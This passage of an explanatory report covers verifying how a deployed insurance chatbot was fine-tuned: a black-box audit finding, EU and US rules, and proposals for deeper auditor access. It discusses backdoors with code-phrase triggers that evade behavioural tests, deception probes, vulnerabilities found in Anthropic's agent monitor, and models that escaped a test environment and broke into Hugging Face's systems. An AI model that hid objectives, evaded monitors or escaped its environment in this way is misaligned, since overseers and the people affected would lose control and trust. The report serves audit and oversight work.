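> From 2 to 13 November 2026, the auditor queried the Claims Assistant 2.3 service through three ordinary customer accounts. The auditor had the public base model and the 10,000 agreed examples, but not the service's weights, system prompt or training record. On 1,000 random prompts, the service's next word matched the named base model's 600 times and matched that of the closest of six control models, two of them siblings of the base model, 500 times. The service's model probably descends from the named base model. The service gave the planted signature for 47 of 50 planted questions, and the base model gave it for none, so the developer trained on at least some of the agreed data, but the auditor does not know how much. The auditor also drew 3,000 questions at random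 from customers' messages of September and October 2026 and found no harmful advice in the answers. For questions like these, the rate of recognisable harmful advice is below 0.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. To measure detection rates, the auditor fine-tuned 60 copies of the base model and asked them the same questions. The test flagged 18 of the 20 copies trained on the agreed data plus forty harmful examples, none of the 20 that gave harmful advice only after a code phrase, and none of the 20 trained on the agreed data alone. The auditor cannot say whether the service's model has a hidden trigger, whether the developer followed the agreed steps and settings, or whether other customers receive a different model. This finding expires on 28 February 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the weights, system prompt or filters.

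The results from the 60 copies help a reader judge how strong the clean result is as evidence, but they give only rough error rates. With 18 detections in 20, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent. The false alarm rate could be as high as 14 percent. The auditor also wrote the forty harmful examples, and a real developer's might be subtler, so the auditor should attach the examples to the finding.

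The finding gives detection rates rather than a probability that the developer complied, because readers start with different levels of suspicion. If the test catches 90 percent of harmful additions that have no trigger, a clean result lowers a reader's estimate of the chance of such an addition from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, or from 30 percent to about 4 percent.

An audit finding needs an expiry date because a deployed system can change within days. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings list their assumptions and lapse automatically when any assumption no longer holds. The developer might not announce a change, and the version number is only a label the developer chooses. To check for changes, the auditor can keep the service's answers from November and compare them with new ones every month.

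Brundage and colleagues would also let the company correct factual errors before publication, but not influence the conclusions. They expect boards, executives and sometimes regulators to read the full report, and the public to read a summary or redacted version. A summary that leaves out the "no conclusion" paragraph would bring back much of the original overstatement.

### What European law requires

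Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The European Commission says only a small number of providers have such models. The insurance developer is probably not one of them, though the company that made its base model might be.

The law, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires these providers to evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, which here means red-teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including any that arise during development, and report incidents.

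The EU's code of practice sets out these duties in more detail for the companies that sign it. The code requires testers to try hard enough to bring out a model's real abilities and to minimise deception by the model (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2025). It suggests fine-tuning, among other methods.

Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find any such evaluators after reasonable efforts. Adequate access can go well beyond black-box access to include the model's internal activations, its token scores, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures, according to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The company must also submit a safety report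 before release and update it as risks change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, all providers of general-purpose models, including those outside Article 55, must write technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content. The provider writes both, so neither is independent evidence about training.

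### What California and Illinois require

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new frontier models when they release them, and notify the state of serious safety incidents. The Institute for Law and AI describes these as transparency and incident reporting requirements. SB 53 doesn't require particular behavioural tests or an independent audit.

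Illinois's SB 315, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. The auditor would therefore examine training only as far as the company has made promises about it in its framework.

| Law or code | Behavioural tests | Documents | Evidence about training |
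|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Required, including red-teaming | Test records and incident reports | No specific proof; a separate duty covers the summary of training content |
| EU code of practice | Required, usually with outside evaluators | Safety report before release | The developer's own account |
| California SB 53 | No particular tests | Framework, model reports and incident reports | No specific proof |
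| Illinois SB 315 | No particular tests | Framework and annual outside audit | Depends on the framework's promises |

None of these would show whether a developer used 10,000 agreed examples and nothing else. A customer who needs to know that has to ask for a contract that requires the developer to provide the evidence.

### The bills before Congress

Federal law could soon give evaluators much deeper access. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, early December 2026) compares three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

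The SAFE AI Act is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November. Maloy said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed on 2 December.

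The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing a model. Evaluators would need records of computing and training to check a limit on development inputs, because they couldn't check it by questioning the finished model. That makes this provision the part of the three bills most relevant to verifying training. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

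Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent verification organisations instead of government testers. Under the original FRONTIER Act of July, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have licensed these organisations and had 180 days to write the rules for them, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

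The White House is moving faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. How much those auditors can conclude will depend largely on the access developers give them.

### The argument that behavioural evidence can't meet these demands

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that regulators increasingly rely on tests to support claims that tests can't verify. Their reason, which also underlies Santos-Grueiro's theorem, is that a model with a hidden objective can pass exactly the same tests as a model without one. They accept behavioural evidence for more limited claims, such as how biased a model's answers are or whether it has a particular ability.

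They reviewed 17 recent laws, guidelines and agreements from at least 13 jurisdictions, plus four other instruments for comparison. For each, they judged how much access an evaluator would need to check the claims it covers, then compared this with the access evaluators normally get. They call the difference the "audit gap".

None of the seven instruments they discuss in detail was fully verifiable with current access. Singapore's AI Verify came closest, because many of its claims can be split into properties that ordinary tests measure. They rated Article 55 as partly verifiable if evaluators receive better access, and SB 53 as dependent on access that independent evaluators don't yet have at scale.

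The ratings are partly a matter of opinion, because Seth and Sankarapu decided both what access each instrument presupposes and what access evaluators can get. They based their view of what evaluators can get on what four evaluation organisations routinely received under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, excluding one-off arrangements. That rule leaves out the programmes of autumn 2026. They report that the overall result holds under plausible changes to the disputed ratings.

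Seth and Sankarapu's reading of SB 53 is harder to accept. The law requires companies to publish and report, which they can do without proving that their models have no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that complying with a law differs from verifying the underlying claim, so their criticism applies mainly to people who treat compliance as proof of safety. They also write that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties in SB 1047, an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed, but SB 53 also has civil penalties.

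### Whether internal evidence would close the gap

Seth and Sankarapu want legal texts to limit how much weight behavioural evidence can carry. They also want voluntary testing agreements to include three kinds of evidence from inside the model:

- readings from linear probes of the model's internal activity
- activation patching, in which a researcher copies internal activity from one run into another to see what it causes
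- comparisons of the model before and after training

Both work at Lexsi Labs, an interpretability company that could benefit from demand for such methods, but they state that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

Their best evidence is a study in which probes caught between 95 and 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Such a probe would be useful, but most of the answers it flags could be honest if deception is rare. If the insurer's chatbot deceived customers in ten of 10,000 answers, a probe that caught 95 percent of them would find nine or ten and also flag about 100 honest answers, so only about one flagged answer in eleven would be deceptive.

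They also cite the hidden-objective game, but the team that lost it had neither the training data nor interpretability tools. White-box tools had mixed results in AuditBench and the sandbagging game. An auditor using a probe to catch a backdoor would still need an input that contains the trigger.

For the insurance audit, the before-and-after comparison is the most promising item on Seth and Sankarapu's list, but unlike a trustworthy training record, it can't show that forty examples were absent from the data. They treat the verification of records and computing infrastructure as a separate subject, but records are often better evidence for claims about training than anything inside the model.

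### Assurance levels and embedded assessments

Two proposals from 2026 would give auditors access to such records. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. A company could adopt both, because embedded assessments are a way to gather evidence and the assurance levels grade the audit's conclusion.

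Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system's properties. They could report how the insurance chatbot behaves, but would have to attribute most statements about its training to the developer. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. They might check the developer's account against training logs and interviews, and report that it matches.

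At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. This is the level at which an auditor could responsibly write that the developer used nothing else, provided the forty harmful examples counted as significant. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

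Embedded assessments have begun on a small scale. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

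Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. Evaluators would get any information they request unless the company gives a specific reason for refusing. The proposal focuses on the risks of AI that companies use internally, but one of its three priorities is whether models remain aligned throughout their lifecycle, which includes training.

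An evaluator with this access could read the training code, test checkpoints and ask an engineer why a run restarted. These checks are a good way to find mistakes nobody thought to look for, such as the penalty Google accidentally applied to a model's reasoning. They could also support a finding that a particular training run followed its stated method. Ruling out a second, undisclosed run would also require complete records of how the company used its computers. Brundage and colleagues include such records among the information auditors should receive.

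### Developers' concerns

Companies have reasons to resist on-site evaluation. Evaluators may come across trade secrets unrelated to their work or uncover misconduct that exposes the company to lawsuits, and supporting them takes staff time.

Charnock and colleagues think contracts and supervision can manage most of this. A company can keep evaluators away from unrelated projects, restrict what they take off-site, and require a waiting period before they join a competitor. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would reduce the cost. Working on-site may be more secure than remote access, because sensitive files can stay on the company's machines. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

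A company can also use confidentiality to hide unfavourable findings. Charnock and colleagues propose that the company be allowed to redact sensitive details but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and that the evaluator state whether a redaction affects the conclusions.

These concerns are much smaller in the insurance case. The insurer already owns the data, and repeating the whole fine-tuning run costs little. If the developer wants to keep its weights and code secret, the auditor can repeat the run on the developer's premises and leave with only the results. The insurer should write this arrangement into the contract before training starts and require the developer to keep the checkpoints and data order, because the developer can't supply them afterwards if it hasn't kept them.
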